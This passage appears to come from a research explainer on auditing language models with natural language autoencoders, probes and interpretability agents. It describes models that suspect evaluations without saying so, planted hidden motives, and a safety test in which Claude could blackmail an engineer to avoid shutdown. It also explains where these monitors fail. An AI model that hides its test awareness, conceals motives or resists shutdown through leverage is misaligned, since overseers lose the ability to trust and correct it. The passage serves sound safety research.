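Denamganaï built such cases from multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered each question first without a hint, then with one, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If the model switched to D, the hint had caused the answer. In matched control cases, the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model had already chosen. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted letter, so only the run without the hint shows whether the hint caused the answer.

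Probes could partly distinguish the two situations using the activation, ranking a hint-driven case above a control 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma. The explanations were almost no help, as none of the 465 for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no judge that read them gained more than 8%. The tests covered only one position in each prompt, so explanations at other positions might have mentioned a hint.

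A claim-level audit would miss this failure, because an explanation that describes the question accurately but omits the hint contains no false claim. The auditor also has to measure omissions by choosing facts that a probe can read from the activations and counting how many explanations include them. In the hint experiment, none of the explanations mentioned the hint.

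## Drawing safety conclusions from a single explainer

Researchers built the hint experiment so that they would know the right answer. In a real audit nobody knows it, and the team may have only one explainer. Anthropic was in this position when it tried to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Developers usually check for this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute in which recognition rose between two models while unprompted mentions fell. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus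 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned testing unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. They sampled 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated an explanation for each token. A grader model read the explanations and marked the transcript as "aware" if at least one referred to a test. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted because GPQA is a benchmark, but a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format did not, because it only describes the text. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

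The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those, Claude never openly mentioned a test. Anthropic's summary gives 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The researchers also checked 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The measure flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

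### Fifty chances for a false alarm

Suppose Claude suspects nothing, but each explanation has a probability f of mentioning a test anyway. If these false alarms are independent,

share of transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

With f at 1%, the measure would flag about 39% of transcripts. A rate of 1% is plausible. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reported a false-positive rate of about 1% when they used NLAs to detect when the open model Qwen3-8B had made up information. False alarms probably cluster within transcripts, which would make the total lower than 39%, but nobody has measured by how much.

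The 97% agreement doesn't rule out a serious problem. If the other 3% were all false alarms, and false alarms were equally common in ordinary transcripts, the measure would flag 78% of those transcripts. The agreement figure also covers only the grader's judgment of whether an explanation mentioned a test. There was no way to check whether Claude had been thinking about one.

The Claude Code transcripts are better evidence because they test the verbalizer and the grader together. Two flags in 50 transcripts correspond to an f of about 0.08%, and the 95% upper limit of 12% of transcripts corresponds to an f of only 0.26%. But this limit applies only to similar transcripts. Benchmark questions look like test questions, and an NLA's false claims are usually related to the text. If just 0.6% of explanations on SWE-bench Verified mentioned a test only because the questions look like one, the measure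 would reach 26% even if Claude suspected nothing.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* calls a similar problem "text inversion", in which an explainer reconstructs the nearby text instead of describing anything else in the activation. An auditor could check for it by having a model without access to the activations rate how test-like each transcript looks. If that rating predicted the flags equally well, the explanations would have added little.

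### What the validation shows

Since nobody can observe Claude's beliefs directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure responds to changes that should raise or lower suspicion:

- They compared evaluations with real use, and the measure was generally higher on evaluations.
- They steered the model by adding a direction associated with evaluation to its activations. This raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it.
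- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The results are consistent, and they held even where Claude almost never mentioned testing. However, a measure of how test-like the text looks would produce the same results in the comparison with real use and in the rewriting experiment. Steering avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but the added direction becomes part of the activation that the verbalizer describes. The verbalizer might therefore mention testing even if the model's beliefs had not changed.

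More convincing validation would need a known answer for each transcript. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. Across four datasets, the best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.72 at best, and an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations, reached 0.63 at best.

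These results don't show that Anthropic's measure fails, because they don't include tests of NLAs. The symbol is also an imperfect answer key, because it mostly follows exam-style cues rather than signs that a request is a safety test. But if three other methods struggle with a model that relies on obvious cues, an NLA needs to pass the same test before anyone assumes it does better.

### Missed suspicion

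The measure can also be too low. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The measure was lower in this test than the rate at which Claude openly said it suspected a test. The responses run to thousands of tokens and the remark takes up only a few, so a random sample of 50 tokens can easily miss it. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the remark showed no sign that Claude suspected a test.

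If suspicion is visible at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about 300 tokens. Choosing the tokens more carefully may help. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations named a model's secret word far more often at the start of its reply than anywhere else. They also averaged activations over many tokens to cover long transcripts with less computation. Averaging over more tokens made fabricated information easier to detect, up to the length of the fabricated passage, but made secret words harder to detect.

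Because the measure misses some suspicious transcripts and wrongly flags others, we can't treat the share of flagged transcripts as the share in which Claude suspects a test. Suppose the measure flags 26% of transcripts and has a false-alarm rate of 4%. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, the true share is 39% if the measure catches 60% of suspicious transcripts, and 85% if it catches 30%. If the false-alarm rate on benchmark transcripts is instead 26%, the true share could be zero.

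Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise treating the measure as relative and using it to compare evaluations or conditions. If its catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same in two conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. If J is positive, the measured difference has the right sign but is too small. The two rates are nearly the same for two versions of a model that receive the same prompts and share a verbalizer. They probably aren't for a benchmark and ordinary user traffic, which may have very different false-alarm rates.

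### A lead that the training data confirmed

Anthropic used the same kind of explanations more cautiously when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model had already classified the user as a non-native English speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

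They then examined five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply switched to it, and they hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected from this that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They later found training data of this kind.

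Here the researchers used the explanations only to decide where to look. The malformed data existed whether or not the verbalizer was right, and a false lead would have wasted some search time. Finding the data doesn't fully prove that it caused the switching, since testing that directly would require retraining the model without it. But the discovery is much stronger evidence than more explanations from the same verbalizer would be. In the evaluation-awareness study, the explanations are the measurement, so any bias in them biases the conclusion.

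Editing the prompt is a cheaper way to test a suspected cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a pipeline in which an agent finds an odd behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 prompt-editing experiments, sampling new responses each time. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

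The team also tested whether explanations help an agent predict which edits will change a model's behaviour. NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs did not improve the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone. The outputs helped in some cases, but in others they misled the agent or left out what mattered, which offset the gains. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

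NLAs have done better at finding motives that researchers planted. Anthropic gave auditing agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, and agents with an NLA but no access to the training data identified it in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without an NLA did so in less than 3% of runs. Because agents with an NLA still missed the motive in at least 85% of runs, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

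### Agents that gather their own evidence

In most pipelines, a person decides what evidence the explainer receives, but the agent studied in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) designs its own experiments. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain the parts of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. One circuit's task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

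The team compared the agent's explanations with published human ones on six circuit-analysis tasks, using GPT-5 as the judge. The agent did fairly well, though no better than Claude Opus 4.1 working from a fixed set of results in a single pass. But both Claude and GPT-5 had memorized published findings. Without seeing any experimental results, Claude could list the attention heads in the circuit for the Mary and John task by number and describe what each one did.

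Any reliance on memory was easy to miss because Claude didn't mention recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. To find out how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance barely changed until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain Claude's success, but it may have helped. Claude would have no published answer to remember for a component that nobody has studied, so its score on famous circuits may overstate how well it would do in an audit.

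The human answers were not always reliable either. One paper had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A test that treats the published label as correct would penalise an agent for noticing this.

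They propose a test that doesn't need human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team swaps the weights that control where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that control what it passes on (OV), and defines

distance = ½ (d_KQ + d_OV)

where each d measures how much the swap changes the model's predictions for the next token. To judge a grouping of heads, let A be a head's average distance from the others in its group and B its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

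(B − A) / max(A, B)

which is positive if the head is closer to its own group. Random groupings had average scores of −0.28 to −0.18 on the five tasks reported, and the published groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21. The agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, so they were better than random but usually worse than the published ones. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also agreed significantly more with the published ones.

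The swap test checks which heads belong together, not whether the description of their job is right. A group of heads that do the same thing would pass with any label. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and it covers only attention heads. An auditor could try something similar on features with identical explanations. If swapping two "plural nouns" features changed the model's output a lot, the shared label would omit an important difference between them.

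### The case for a single explainer

The most obvious reason to use only one explainer is to save compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining 50 activations per transcript takes 25,000 tokens. A second NLA would double that and need its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run even one NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

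A single explainer also uses more consistent language than several would. If one explainer wrote "benchmark" where another wrote "exam format", a grader that counts mentions of testing would treat the same content differently. A single explainer's errors also do less harm to comparisons when they affect every condition equally.

That advantage is smaller when comparing model releases, because Anthropic trained a separate NLA for each of the Claude models it studied. The training budgets differed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison. If measured awareness falls from one release to the next, the new verbalizer could be the cause. An auditor could use the old verbalizer on both models instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalizers transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but did not study this carefully.

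A single explainer is therefore a reasonable choice if the auditor spends some of the savings on other kinds of evidence.

### Blind spots and inherited habits

Running the same explainer again won't reveal what it always misses. In Anthropic's test with the hidden motive, explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, but those from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who had only the later layer's explanations could have concluded that the motive was absent.

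Reading several layers reduces this risk. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA activations from 28 layers at once, which improved its detection of secret words that were easier to find in early layers. A different method can also confirm a finding. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence an output, supported this.

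An NLA can also pick up habits from the Claude-written guesses used to start its training, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduce unknown biases. Training tends to remove habits that don't help reconstruction, such as the demand to destroy Carthage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which describes that experiment, reports that a love of Carthage woven through the guesses also nearly vanished within 200 steps. A habit of calling exam-like text a "benchmark" could survive because it helps identify the text. An auditor could test for this by training a second NLA on guesses that never mention testing and seeing whether its explanations still mention it.

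### The same model as explainer and scorer

When one model writes explanations and also grades them, it may approve its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop. They also note earlier findings that models can write misleading feature labels that pass automated checks.

Using a scorer from another company helps only partly. Haklay and colleagues' agent and judge came from different companies, yet both had memorized the same published circuit. The auditor therefore also needs activation tests or prompt edits, whose results don't depend on a scoring model, and a random sample of explanations for people to read.

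### A copy of the model under study

An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it explains, so it may be able to put into words what the original doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify writers' ages and native languages, and when books were written. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given NLA explanations than when given the text itself.

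The verbalizer started as a copy of the Claude model with the hidden motive, which had learned about an invented Oxford study during training. When an explanation named the study, the information could therefore have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Running the same verbalizer on activations from a model that had never learned about the study would help distinguish the two.

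The copy might also share the original's tendency to withhold information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that training rewards the verbalizer for encoding the activation fully, so it may be honest even when the original model isn't. Their hidden-motive test offers some support, because the explanations revealed a motive that they had trained the original to conceal. But this is one case, and a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. An auditor can compare the NLA with a verbalizer trained on an earlier version of the model, or with a simple probe, which doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe itself.

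### Training that rewards reassuring explanations

Efforts to make an explainer more accurate can make it less informative. Bazzani and Mossing tried penalising false claims throughout training. False claims became less frequent, apparently because the explanations became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two other universities. The one trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement" with some Korean connection, which is harder to fault but much less useful.

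The researchers got better results by adding the reward only for the last 50 training steps, which made claims more accurate without making them much vaguer. Even then, the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. An auditor who compared measured awareness before and after such a change in training could mistake the explainer's lower sensitivity for a drop in the model's awareness.

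Better reconstruction does not guarantee more informative explanations either. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written.

The auditor should choose the explainer by its results on cases with known answers, then keep it fixed while comparing models. Transcripts in which a model openly says it suspects a test can serve as these cases, although unspoken suspicion may be harder to detect. After any change to the explainer, the auditor should measure again how many known cases it catches and how many false claims it makes. Developers should avoid using the measure of test awareness as a training target, because the figure would be equally low whether the model had stopped suspecting tests or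 the explainer had learned not to mention them.
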